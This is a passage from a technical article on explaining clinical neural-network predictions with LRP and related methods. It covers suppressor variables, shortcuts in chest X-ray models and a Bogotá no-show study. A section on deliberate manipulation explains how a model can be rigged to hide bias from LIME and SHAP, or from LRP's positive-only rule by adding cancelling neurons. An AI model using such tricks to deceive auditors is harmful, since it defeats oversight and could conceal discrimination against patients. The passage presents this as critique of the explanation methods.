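- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the reference.
- The method is linear. In a model without interactions, each variable gets the score it would get on its own.
- The variable can take many values near the patient's, and some of the reference values lie outside that range.
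- The network is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with many different behaviours further away.

Bilodeau and colleagues judge a way of reading an explanation as one would a diagnostic test, by its sensitivity and specificity. Their theorem shows that, under these premises, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two than random guessing. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which fail the last premise, or Yang and colleagues' therapy model, because the third premise excludes 0/1 variables. It would apply to SHAP scores for a network that uses laboratory values directly.

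The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients because they are complete and linear, but it doesn't automatically cover LRP. With the basic rule and a separate share for biases, LRP isn't complete, because the total of its scores can differ from the change in output, as it does in the ward model. In model B, with the breathing rate measured from 20, the basic rule gives the rate a score of −0.1 × 6 = −0.6. The sign is right for the effect of one more breath per minute but wrong for the comparison with a patient at 20.

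The theorem is about what a user can infer about the network from the scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable properties, and that methods must therefore disagree.

### Methods that disagree

Explanations still often disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same researchers compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

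Two methods can give conflicting explanations that are both correct, since they may use different reference values or explain different outputs. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are faithful, because methods with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. A clinic using such a network would see fewer conflicts but would still have to test whether the explanations were right.

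Explanations can also conflict because the networks differ. Clinical records contain many variables that carry almost the same information, such as systolic and mean blood pressure. Two training runs may produce networks that predict equally well, one relying on systolic pressure and the other on mean pressure. A faithful ranking must put a different variable first for each network, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them.

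*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this argument into a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when variables are strongly correlated. A complete ranking orders every pair of variables, so one way to avoid the conflict is to report the two pressures as tied. A hospital that retrains its model every year should therefore expect some of the displayed reasons to change even if the predictions don't.

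### Deliberate manipulation

A supplier could also design a network to give misleading explanations, using a technique suited to the explanation method. Sixt and colleagues cite a biased classifier that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods feed artificial cases to the model, so a rigged model can detect these cases and give them unbiased predictions while it discriminates against real people. The same technique could defeat a deletion test.

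LRP uses the network's internal weights and doesn't need artificial cases, but some of its rules are easy to fool in another way. Take the no-show network and add two hidden neurons that both equal ReLU(F). Give one an output weight of 27 and the other −27. They always cancel, so the prediction is the same for every patient. These are the scores for the patient at 73%:

| Rule and network | Lead time | Friday | Over 50 |
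|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, original | 4 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Basic, with added neurons | 4 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Positive-only, original | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Positive-only, with added neurons | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 |

The positive-only rule ignores the neuron with the negative weight and assigns 90% of the relevance to the other one. The explanation then shows Friday as the main reason and gives lead time almost no relevance. Someone could hide a variable such as ethnicity in the same way. This method doesn't work against the basic rule, because its scores depend only on the patient's values and the gradient, which the added neurons don't change. However, the shifts of input values that Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated can still distort the basic rule's scores.

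### Recent comparisons

LRP has done well in recent tests on large networks. In their 2026 single-cell study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran deletion tests on three transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. The results are differences between the lowest-first and highest-first runs, so higher is better:

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2) | scGPT |
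|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights held constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP did best on all three networks, but the researchers also used this test to choose the combination of LRP rules for each network, which gave LRP more chances to do well than a method tested in only one version. This could matter for the Pythia model, where integrated gradients did only slightly worse than the weaker version of LRP. It can't explain the results for the other two networks, where both versions of LRP did far better than every other method.

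Choosing the rules on one set of cells and reporting results on another would remove the advantage due to luck, but the chosen rules would still be the ones that suit this kind of deletion. A different kind of test is therefore more informative. The researchers ran one on the network that predicts the effects of disturbing a gene. They switched off the input that identifies the disturbed gene, and the resulting changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the LRP scores for that input. Swapping one attention rule for the other hardly changed the rankings in that network.

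*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP with direct interventions inside language models as they completed sentences in which one person gives something to another. The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with the activity it had when the names in the sentence were swapped, and measured the effect on the output. This is more realistic than deleting words because the replacement comes from another normal sentence. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for estimates based on gradients and 0.956 for estimates based on LRP.

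### From large networks to small clinical ones

These comparisons involve networks with a dozen or more layers, in which gradients are noisy, and LRP's special rules help largely by reducing this noise. A risk model with a few dozen variables and one or two hidden layers has much less gradient noise, so LRP's advantage over gradient × input is likely to be smaller. With LRP's basic rule there is no advantage, because the two methods are the same.

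The positive-only rule should also lose less information in a shallow network. Recurrent networks are an exception because they repeat the same calculation for each event, which makes them deep when the history is long. Sixt and colleagues expect positive-only rules to fail there too, although they didn't test this.

A heatmap with a few hundred wrong pixels can still show where the cat is in a photograph, but in a list of ten named variables, one score with the wrong sign may mislead a doctor. Patient records also mix units and categories and contain many correlated variables, so the choice of reference and the training run both affect the scores more visibly than they do for images. A good average result in a deletion test on photographs is therefore weak evidence that the sign next to "low albumin" is correct.

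Developers can check small networks directly. To answer specific questions about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs, which can work better than complex attribution methods. With 33 variables, changing each one alone and every pair together takes only 561 runs per patient. If the replacement values come from similar patients, few of the resulting cases will be impossible. The developers can then compare the LRP scores, including their signs, with the network's responses before any clinician sees the scores.

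## Whether a relevant variable is a risk factor or a cause

A faithful relevance score shows that the network used a variable, but the variable may be neither a risk factor nor a cause. A risk factor is a variable associated with the outcome among patients, and a cause is one that would change the outcome if it were changed.

### A variable that only removes noise

Suppose a blood test gives a signal of 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it. The laboratory's instrument drifts from day to day, and the drift adds to every reading. The laboratory also runs a control sample, which shows the drift alone:

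x₁ (patient's sample) = disease signal + drift

x₂ (control sample) = drift

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The LRP scores are then x₁ and −x₂:

| Disease | Drift | Score, patient's sample | Score, control sample | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Yes | 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| No | −2 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| No | 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The control sample is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another variable. Its score depends only on the drift, so it gets the same +2 in the first row as in the third, where the patient is healthy. In the first row, that score makes the control sample look like the main evidence for the disease, while the patient's own blood seems to count against it.

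The scores describe the model correctly. Setting the control reading to 0 in the first row changes the output from 1 to −1, so the reading's removal effect is 2, the same as its score.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analyse this example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), along with a more general one in which the noise in the two variables is only partly correlated. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives x₁ and x₂ weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With a correlation of 0.9 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large in magnitude as the weight of x₁. LRP multiplies weights by values, so its scores are less uneven. In this set-up the suppressor's score is usually the smaller of the two, but it can be the larger for a single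 patient, as in the first row.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to correct for age, so age gets a score even though it is unrelated to the disease.

### Should the data decide what counts as relevant?

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define a correct explanation before they design methods to produce one. As a minimum, they propose the statistical association property, which requires that a variable get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. In their view, the usual purposes of explanations all depend on this property, whether a doctor is rejecting a model for using an irrelevant variable, a scientist is looking for new risk factors, or a ward team is looking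 for something to treat.

LRP, SHAP and integrated gradients all lack the property. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help, because the weights of a linear model have the same problem. Deletion tests can't reveal it either, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found the problem in simulations with known answers, where many popular methods performed poorly.

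Methods can reject suppressors if they use the patient data as well as the network. One such method, Pattern, scores each variable by its covariance with the model's output. Across the four patients in the table, the covariance is 1 for the patient's sample and 0 for the control sample. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for more complex models. Changing the reference value can also work. If the reference is a case with the same drift and no disease signal, both of its readings are −2 and the scores in the first row become 1 and 0. But finding this reference requires knowing which part of a reading is drift, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

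The main reply is that LRP is supposed to explain the model, which is in line with its definition in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that explaining the model and explaining the data are both legitimate, and that the choice depends on the use. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. A version of SHAP that varies the inputs independently gave body mass index a score of zero, while a version that accounts for correlations gave it some credit because it is correlated with variables the model does use.

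The first version was more useful for loan applicants who wanted to change a model's decision. The second was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined the response to a drug in a simulation. *AttributionLab* (2023) adds that a trained network may ignore an informative variable, so the data alone can't show what the network used.

The proposed criterion also handles interactions poorly. In the earlier no-show network, a long lead time raises the predicted risk of a no-show at first visits and lowers it at check-ups. If half the appointments at each lead time are check-ups, lead time has no overall association with no-shows. Under the criterion, lead time would then get no score, even though it determines each patient's prediction. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

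The suppressor's score is worth keeping in a clinical display if the list is headed "used by the model" rather than "evidence of disease", which would be inaccurate. If someone entered the control reading as 0 instead of −2, the model would classify a sick patient as healthy, so a doctor checking the prediction needs to know that it depends on that entry.

### Correlated variables

Correlated variables can also get misleading scores when all of them are informative. Suppose that systolic and mean blood pressure, both standardised, are always equal, and that a patient has a value of 1 for each. These three linear models make the same prediction for every patient:

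| Model | Score, systolic | Score, mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Model A puts all the weight on one variable, model B splits it, and model C makes high mean pressure look protective. Training choices affect which model results. As Chen and colleagues point out, the lasso, a common penalty on the weights, tends to pick single variables from a correlated group, while the elastic net spreads the weight among them. In real data the two pressures differ slightly, and model C would also respond to the gap between them, which may be informative. A negative score therefore isn't necessarily an error, but it doesn't show that high mean pressure protects patients. Patient A's scores may be an example, since old age counted for antihormone therapy and being postmenopausal counted slightly against it.

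According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, retraining could change the SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The proposed remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, but that average describes the whole group, and a hospital usually runs only one model. A simpler option is to add up the scores of variables that measure nearly the same thing, which gives 2 for all three models above, though someone has to decide beforehand which variables belong together.

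### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a variable that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a network can learn to recognise the machine's marker instead of the disease. The marker is then a risk factor in that dataset, and a faithful explanation should give it a high score.

In patient records, a treatment can also signal risk without causing it. For example, a sepsis model may receive drug orders as inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so an order raises the predicted risk and gets a large positive score. The score reflects the doctor's suspicion, and reading it as a reason to stop the drug would be dangerous. Testing the model at another hospital may not expose this shortcut, because doctors there also give antibiotics for suspected sepsis. The developers have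 to exclude orders that follow from the suspicion.

LRP became known for finding shortcuts when its heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a medical example with an extension of LRP. They built a COVID-19 classifier on top of a network already trained on medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but on images from one of its two sources it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The explanations showed that the underlying network represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them.

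### A worked case: chest X-rays and lung segmentation

In *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, Bassi and Attux (2022) tested whether removing the background prevents such shortcuts. Their networks classified X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The 396 COVID-19 training images came from one public collection, while all 1,295 pneumonia images and most of the 1,295 normal ones came from another. A network could therefore do well by recognising an image's source, for example from lettering outside the lungs.

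The researchers compared two networks with the same type of classifier. One first located the lungs and blanked out the rest of the image, a step called lung segmentation, and the other used the whole image. The test set had 50 images per diagnosis, all from hospitals that supplied no training images.

| | With segmentation | Without segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 69.5–82.6% | 64.6–78.6% |
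| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.906 |

With segmentation, the LRP heatmaps had almost no relevance outside the lungs. This was nearly guaranteed, because the classifier received images with the background blanked out. Without segmentation, the heatmap of one of the same X-rays had relevance inside and outside the lungs. This suggests a shortcut, but Bassi and Attux show it for only one image.

The gain in accuracy amounts to seven of the 150 X-rays, and the intervals overlap widely. Similar networks had scored above 90% on images from the same sources as their training data, which is better evidence of a shortcut, although differences between patients and equipment may explain part of the drop from those scores.

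The researchers also compared heatmaps with radiologists' severity grades for six lung zones. Zones with higher grades usually had more relevance for COVID-19, but one zone with the highest grade had relevance mainly for pneumonia. This comparison used three X-rays of a single patient, all from the training data.

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) provide much stronger evidence in a follow-up study, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. They planted a shortcut by adding a different geometric shape to the background for each diagnosis. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect classifier. An ordinary network scored 0.775 when the shapes matched the diagnoses, 0.434 without shapes and 0.195 when the shapes pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Its LRP heatmaps highlighted the shapes.

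A network trained with a penalty for LRP relevance outside the lungs scored 0.775 in all three conditions, so reducing the background's relevance had stopped it from using the planted shapes. A penalty on gradient × input worked less well, and that network's score fell from 0.542 to 0.417 when the shapes were misleading. In a separate test on X-rays from other hospitals, without planted shapes, the network with the LRP penalty scored 0.773, one with lung segmentation scored 0.645, and an ordinary one scored 0.546.

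### When a highlighted marker is not a shortcut

A heatmap can highlight a marker even if the network never learned it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had one, and in the third, none did. The first group of networks learned the shortcut, as shown by a drop in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

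The LRP heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. On watermarked test pictures, the watermark's area got about twice the average relevance in all three groups. With the ε rule, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 67% of the variation in the area's relevance. The network's training explained only 3%, though some networks had learned the watermark as a shortcut and others had seen it equally often with both animals. The result also depended on how the researchers coded brightness. When high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, adding the watermark lowered the area's relevance under the ε rule, as one might expect from a method that multiplies weights by pixel values.

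Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is and little on the model. This goes further than their evidence, since they discarded the signs of the scores and tested only one type of network. The watermark may also have affected the predictions of all three groups of networks. Networks in the second group may have used it as a suppressor, to cancel its effect on the picture beneath. Those in the third were trained without watermarks, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one. The relevance scores could therefore be faithful in all three cases.

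Even so, the experiment shows that a highlighted marker is not enough to establish that a network relies on a shortcut. Developers who find a highlighted marker should remove or swap it and see whether the predictions change, as Bassi and colleagues did with their shapes. They should also test the network on patients among whom the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis.

### What would justify changing a variable

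Before acting on a variable, a clinic needs an estimate of its intervention effect, which is how much changing the variable would change the patient's outcome. LRP scores don't provide this, and neither does rerunning the network with a different input. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which seldom hold. Interpretability may make it easier to identify cause and effect between a network's inputs and outputs, a common claim that Mesinovic and colleagues repeat, but it doesn't follow that interpretability identifies what causes the patient's outcome.

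Lead time is a variable that a clinic can change. Suppose that urgent patients miss 5% of their appointments and routine patients miss 30%, however long they wait, and that the clinic gives most of the early slots to urgent patients:

| Lead time | Urgent patients | Routine patients | Missed appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 | 10 of 100 |
| Long | 20 | 80 | 25 of 100 |

A model trained only on lead time would learn a logit of −2.2 for short waits and −1.1 for long ones, so a long lead time gets a score of +1.1. Changing the input from long to short lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 10%. But if the clinic moves a routine patient to an earlier slot, that patient's risk stays at 30%.

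In another clinic, the same 10% and 25% could arise because patients forget appointments they booked long ago. The model and the score would be identical, but earlier slots would prevent no-shows. To find out which clinic it resembles, a hospital could offer earlier slots to a random selection of patients and compare attendance. It could also compare patients of equal urgency in its existing records, but this works only if the records cover everything that affects both the lead time and attendance.

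Age can help predict who will attend, but clinics can't change it. Being over 50 might be a proxy for retirement, fewer childcare duties or more contact with the clinic, and the relevance score doesn't show which. If younger patients miss appointments because they can't leave work, evening slots might help and reminders probably wouldn't. A patient who has a lower predicted risk but forgets appointments might benefit more from a reminder. Managers who use predicted risk to decide who gets a text message, as in Bogotá, therefore also need to know how much the message changes attendance in each group.

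## Using signed scores to manage missed appointments

Bogotá's health authority runs a programme in which community workers visit low-income households, assess people's health risks and book a first appointment for anyone who needs one. By the end of 2018, patients were missing 35% or more of the appointments in some services, and only 30% of appointments met the authority's target for waiting time. Barrera Ferro and colleagues built a model to help the programme's managers decide which patients to support, and they explained its predictions with LRP. As far as they knew, nobody had used LRP to study missed appointments before.

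The managers wanted to divide patients into three groups by predicted risk. The 30% at lowest risk would get no extra help. The next 40% would get something cheap, such as a text message, and the 30% at highest risk would get personal attention, such as an education programme. A useful model puts most of the future no-shows in the top group and very few in the bottom group. Assigning patients at random would put 30% of the no-shows in each of those two groups.

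### What the network caught

The data covered 53,311 appointments from 2017 and 2018 in the south-west of the city, and the team trained separate models for four services. Patients missed 29% of the appointments. The rate was lowest, at 21%, for patients in the senior service who waited up to 15 days, and highest, at 39%, for young adults who waited more than 60 days.

The models used the patient's age, gender and home zone, and the appointment's facility, lead time, month and weekday. The neural network had one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. The team also tried embeddings, which replace each category with a few learned numbers, but these did not help. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

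In the last three columns below, the first number is the percentage of no-shows in the top group and the second is the percentage in the bottom group:

| Service | Appointments | No-show rate | Network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral health | 22,613 | 30% | 70 / 2 | 55 / 9 | 39 / 17 |
| Growth and development (children) | 7,243 | 27% | 80 / 2 | 64 / 3 | 41 / 17 |
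| Young adults | 12,124 | 33% | 67 / 3 | 55 / 9 | 41 / 20 |
| Seniors | 11,331 | 24% | 75 / 2 | 61 / 6 | 40 / 21 |
| Average | – | – | 73 / 2.25 | 58.75 / 6.75 | 40.25 / 18.75 |

Some of the averages in the paper's text don't match these figures. Barrera Ferro and colleagues conclude that the network puts around 80% of no-shows in the top group, but that is true only of the children's service. They also report an average improvement of 14% over the random forest and 62% over the regression. The 14% is correct as a difference in percentage points, but the relative improvement is 24%. The improvement over the regression is 33 percentage points, or 81% in relative terms.

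For every 1,000 oral-health appointments, about 295 end in a no-show. The network would put 207 of these in the top group and 6 in the bottom group, compared with 115 and 50 for the regression. If personal attention prevented a quarter of the no-shows in the top group, the programme would save 52 appointments with the network and 29 with the regression. That difference is large for a programme with a fixed budget, and is the main argument for using a model that needs LRP to explain it.

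### Whether the gain is credible

In the network's lowest-risk group, only about 2% of oral-health patients missed their appointments. No single variable separates patients this well. Among oral-health patients with a lead time of up to 15 days, 23% missed their appointments. Across the four services, patients missed about 8% of appointments on Sundays, the day with the lowest rate. The models had no record of past no-shows, which other studies have found to be a good predictor.

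Barrera Ferro and colleagues use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, to measure how strongly each variable is associated with attendance. They report no value above 0.037, which would make every variable almost useless on its own. But the values for lead time look like squares of the correct ones. Recalculating them from the published counts gives 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the service, which still indicates weak associations.

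Variables that are each weakly associated with missed appointments can still predict them accurately in combination. A neural network or a random forest can learn, for example, that a long lead time matters differently for first visits than for check-ups.

The gain may instead come from related appointments appearing in both the training and test data. The team split the appointments at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The children's service had 7,243 appointments, and 49 facilities, 12 months and 7 weekdays allow 4,116 combinations even before counting zones. Many combinations therefore contain only a few children, some of them probably siblings whom a parent brought on the same day. If one sibling is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a flexible model can predict the second from the first. This would improve the test results but wouldn't help predict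 next year's appointments. Training on 2017 and testing on 2018 would have shown how much of the gain carries over to a new year. The team published their code with a randomly generated database, so outsiders can't run this check on the real records.

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same programme. *Improving Access to Healthcare among Low-income Populations* (Barrera Ferro, 2022) analysed 23,384 cervical cancer screening appointments from 2017 to 2019. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.65 for a regression. The 30% of appointments it ranked as highest risk included over 70% of the no-shows, compared with 41% for the regression. This is much the same pattern as before, and it supports the idea that combinations of variables matter in these records. However, the study again split the data at random, and it used neither a neural network nor LRP.

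The thesis also leaves the size of the gain uncertain. About 40% of the women missed their appointments, so a top group containing 70% of the no-shows would have a no-show rate of 93%. In a later chapter, which uses slightly different variables, about 70% of the women in the top group missed their appointments.

Studies elsewhere give mixed support. According to Barrera Ferro and colleagues, a study of 73,811 appointments in Indianapolis found that a neural network did worse than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.81. *Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment* reports that models for a Boston children's clinic identified 83% of no-shows with a false alert rate below 17%. If that rate is the share of kept appointments that the models flagged, they flagged about 30% of all appointments, as in Bogotá. Results like Bogotá's are therefore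 possible, but the Boston models used each patient's past no-shows, which were the strongest predictor.

### Ten patients in blue and red

The heat map in the Bogotá study has one column for each of ten patients in the children's service. Its 16 rows are categories such as "Day: Friday" and "Zone: 45". Positive scores are blue, negative scores are red, and the shading shows their size. The team's rule for reading them is that a large positive score strongly supports the class that the network chose. Applied to the ten columns, the rule gives blue two opposite meanings:

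| Columns | Predicted no-show risk | Class chosen | Blue means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 95%, 95%, 95%, 93%, 92% | no-show | higher risk |
| 6 to 10 | 4%, 4%, 2%, 1%, 1% | attendance | lower risk |

Barrera Ferro and colleagues describe only the first column in words. The month contributed most to the prediction that this patient would miss the appointment, and lead time and age also supported it. The weekday and the patient's zone favored attendance.

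Friday is the only weekday among the rows, so the first patient's appointment was presumably on a Friday, and the network counted this toward attendance. In the regression for the same service, Friday slightly lowers the odds of attending. The network may have learned that Fridays suit certain families, but one cell is very little evidence for that and doesn't give a manager good reason to move more children to Fridays.

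The paper doesn't give the propagation rule or the starting value for the backward pass. The team's reading is correct if they started from a probability, as Yang and colleagues did, or from the logit of whichever class the network chose. If they started from the no-show logit, blue means higher risk in all ten columns, and a manager who follows the team's reading will misread the last five. If they started from the attendance logit, the manager may misread the first five instead.

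This uncertainty also affects the team's main conclusion from the heat map. They infer that the network takes context into account because the same variable can have positive scores for some patients and negative scores for others. But under their rule, a variable that always lowers the risk would be red in the first five columns and blue in the last five. A change of colour suggests an interaction only among patients with the same predicted class. The team write that the signs vary regardless of the predicted risk, which suggests that some rows change colour within one half of the map.

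They followed this up by adding interactions between gender, age and weekday to a regression. Girls were somewhat more likely than boys to miss appointments on Saturdays and Wednesdays, although gender made almost no difference overall. This is a good use of a heat map, because they checked what the scores suggested against the attendance records. The regression also gives managers something more reliable to act on than the colours for ten patients.

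The heat map includes "Gender: F" but not "Gender: M", most likely because the network had no input for "male". The team used the regression to help choose the network's inputs, and its lasso penalty tends to drop redundant variables, such as the second of two genders. A boy would then have a zero for the female input, and an input of zero gets no score. Some weekdays are probably missing for a similar reason. In the children's service, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday had no effect in the regression, so the network may have had no inputs for them.

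Managers who compare the heat map with the regression face another reversal, because the regression's odds ratios are for attendance and a ratio below 1 means more no-shows. In the children's service, December has a ratio of 0.51, so the odds of attending are about half those in a month with a ratio of 1. In logits, December contributes −0.67 to attendance and +0.67 to a no-show. A patient at 95% risk with a December appointment could therefore have a number below 1 in the regression and a blue cell in the heat map, both of which indicate a no-show. Reporting the odds of a no-show instead would give December a ratio of 1.96 and remove this source of confusion.

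All ten patients have extreme predictions. The difficult cases for managers are near the boundaries between the three groups, where a small change in the evidence determines whether a family gets a text message or personal contact. A heat map of patients just above and below each boundary would be more useful and would probably show more conflicting reasons.

### What the managers did with it

In feedback sessions, managers told the team the results were easy to understand and could improve the service. Their comments were about the project's results in general, and the team didn't compare managers who saw the heat map with managers who saw only the probabilities. The team also doesn't report testing whether managers read the colours correctly, so its claim that the heat map makes the results "immediately understandable" is an opinion. Two years later, Barrera Ferro listed as a limitation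 of the research that interpreting the results might require basic knowledge of operational research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. A course with places for ten managers was in preparation.

The planned three-way split groups patients by predicted probability alone, so the reasons behind a prediction don't affect it. They could matter at the next step, when someone decides what kind of help to offer. A patient with a high score for lead time might get an earlier slot, and one with a high score for the facility might get an appointment elsewhere. Both choices would rest on guesses about causes, so the programme would have to test them. The study included no interventions designed around the scores, so it can't show whether the scores would have led to better choices than the probabilities alone.

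When the study came out in 2020, the health authority was starting to pilot the interventions, and a web-based tool was to follow once the pilot had been evaluated. In March 2020, the city went into lockdown and paused its preventive programmes for two years. Barrera Ferro wrote in 2022 that the outreach programme's impact had not yet been formally assessed, and warned that attendance patterns might have changed since the pandemic. If they had, the models would need new data before anyone could use them.

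The team then interviewed 60 women for *Understanding no-show behaviour for cervical cancer screening appointments among hard-to-reach women*. All of them had missed a screening appointment, and the models had put them at medium or high risk. Eighteen described problems with paperwork, queues or unclear procedures, 12 mentioned long waits for an appointment, 11 had to look after family members, another 11 forgot, and five mentioned embarrassment about the examination.

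Of these reasons, only the wait for an appointment is an input to the models. LRP can't assign relevance to a variable that the network never received, so a faithful heat map would have shown these women's zone, age and appointment month but left out most of their reasons. Some of the women also said they went to the clinic but staff didn't examine them because they'd had sex the night before. If the clinic recorded those visits as no-shows, the model was partly predicting the clinic's failure to explain its requirements.

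Barrera Ferro, Bayer and colleagues (2022), in *Improving intervention design to promote cervical cancer screening among hard-to-reach women*, surveyed 1,699 women about their beliefs, barriers to screening and how serious they thought cervical cancer was. Adding the answers to the administrative data improved the predictions. Barriers and perceived seriousness are also closer to something a health worker could discuss than "Zone: 45" is.

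### Extra help or a double-booked slot

Some of the patterns in the Bogotá data follow poverty and crime. In the oral-health regression, 67% of the zones with higher no-show risk were low-income, while 63% of those with lower risk were middle-income. In the seniors' service, by contrast, 75% of the higher-risk zones were middle-income. The four facilities that had more no-shows than expected in every service were all in the neighbourhoods with the most reported crime. On the heat map, these facts would appear only as a zone number or the name of a facility. A manager can't tell from the score whether patients from a zone lack bus fare, can't leave work or are afraid to travel.

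Whether such a score is fair to use depends on what the clinic does with it. In the Bogotá plan, patients with a high predicted risk get more help. If living in a poor zone raises the predicted risk, poor patients are more likely to get personal attention, and a wrong prediction only wastes some of the budget.

Overbooking uses the same prediction in a way that can harm the patient. Suppose that patients from a poorer zone miss 35% of their appointments and patients from a wealthier zone miss 20%, and that a clinic double-books anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. When two patients from the poorer zone share a slot, there is a 42% chance that both will come and a 12% chance that neither will. A patient who does come has a 65% chance of finding someone else in the same slot. Patients from the wealthier zone are never double-booked. Reliable patients from the poorer zone, who are the majority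 there, are therefore made to share slots because of how their neighbours behave.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* describes this effect in American clinics, where scheduling systems that predict attendance are likely to put Black patients into double-booked slots more often. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* cites a study of 44 clinics in which African American patients missed appointments at 1.8 times the rate of white patients, and Latino patients at twice the rate. An accurate model will reproduce these differences even without race as an input if address, insurance or past no-shows carry the same information.

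Barrera Ferro and colleagues also suggest planning overbooking around the months and facilities with high no-show rates. In Bogotá, this could mean more double-booking at the four facilities in high-crime neighbourhoods. Managers would see the same relevance score for a facility whether the prediction was used to offer help or to overbook, so a display should show which use is intended.

Extra help can also be unfair if the model misses the people who need it. In the screening programme, women whom the random forest gave more than a 70% chance of attending would get no help. Barrera Ferro found that this group included fewer than 1% of the no-shows among better-off women but more than 3% of the no-shows among the poorest. Relevance scores can't reveal this gap, because it depends on which patients missed their appointments. The gap could exist even if every income-related variable had a score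 of zero.

The remedy in the thesis is to use a different cut-off for the poorest women. An optimisation program chooses the two cut-offs so that as many women as possible are correctly left without help, while limiting the difference between the two groups' error rates. The error here is leaving a woman without help who then misses her appointment. For a no-help group of up to 1,500 women, the results were:

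| Difference in error rates | Women correctly left without help |
|---|---|
| 19 points (no limit) | 1,364 |
| 5 points | 1,361 |
| 0.1 points | 1,281 |
| 0 | 600 |

Reducing the gap from 19 points to 5 results in only three fewer correct decisions, while removing the last tenth of a point results in 681 fewer. The managers could therefore make the split much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as they don't insist on exact equality. Barrera Ferro, Brailsford and Chapman have since published the approach in *Improving fairness in machine learning-enabled affirmative actions* (2025). It addresses unequal errors through the decision rule, which managers can change without retraining the model or altering its explanations.

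### Later tools and hospital use

More recent no-show studies tend to use other explanation methods. Yiye, Ugbomeh and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating key contributors to hospital appointment no-shows using explainable AI*, trained six models on 110,527 Brazilian appointments and explained them with SHAP and LIME. Both methods ranked the number of missed appointments first for every model, but the rest of their rankings differed. For the neural network, SHAP ranked waiting time and being male next, while LIME ranked age and text reminders next. Yiye and colleagues warn that the score for being male could reinforce gender bias, but didn't investigate this further.

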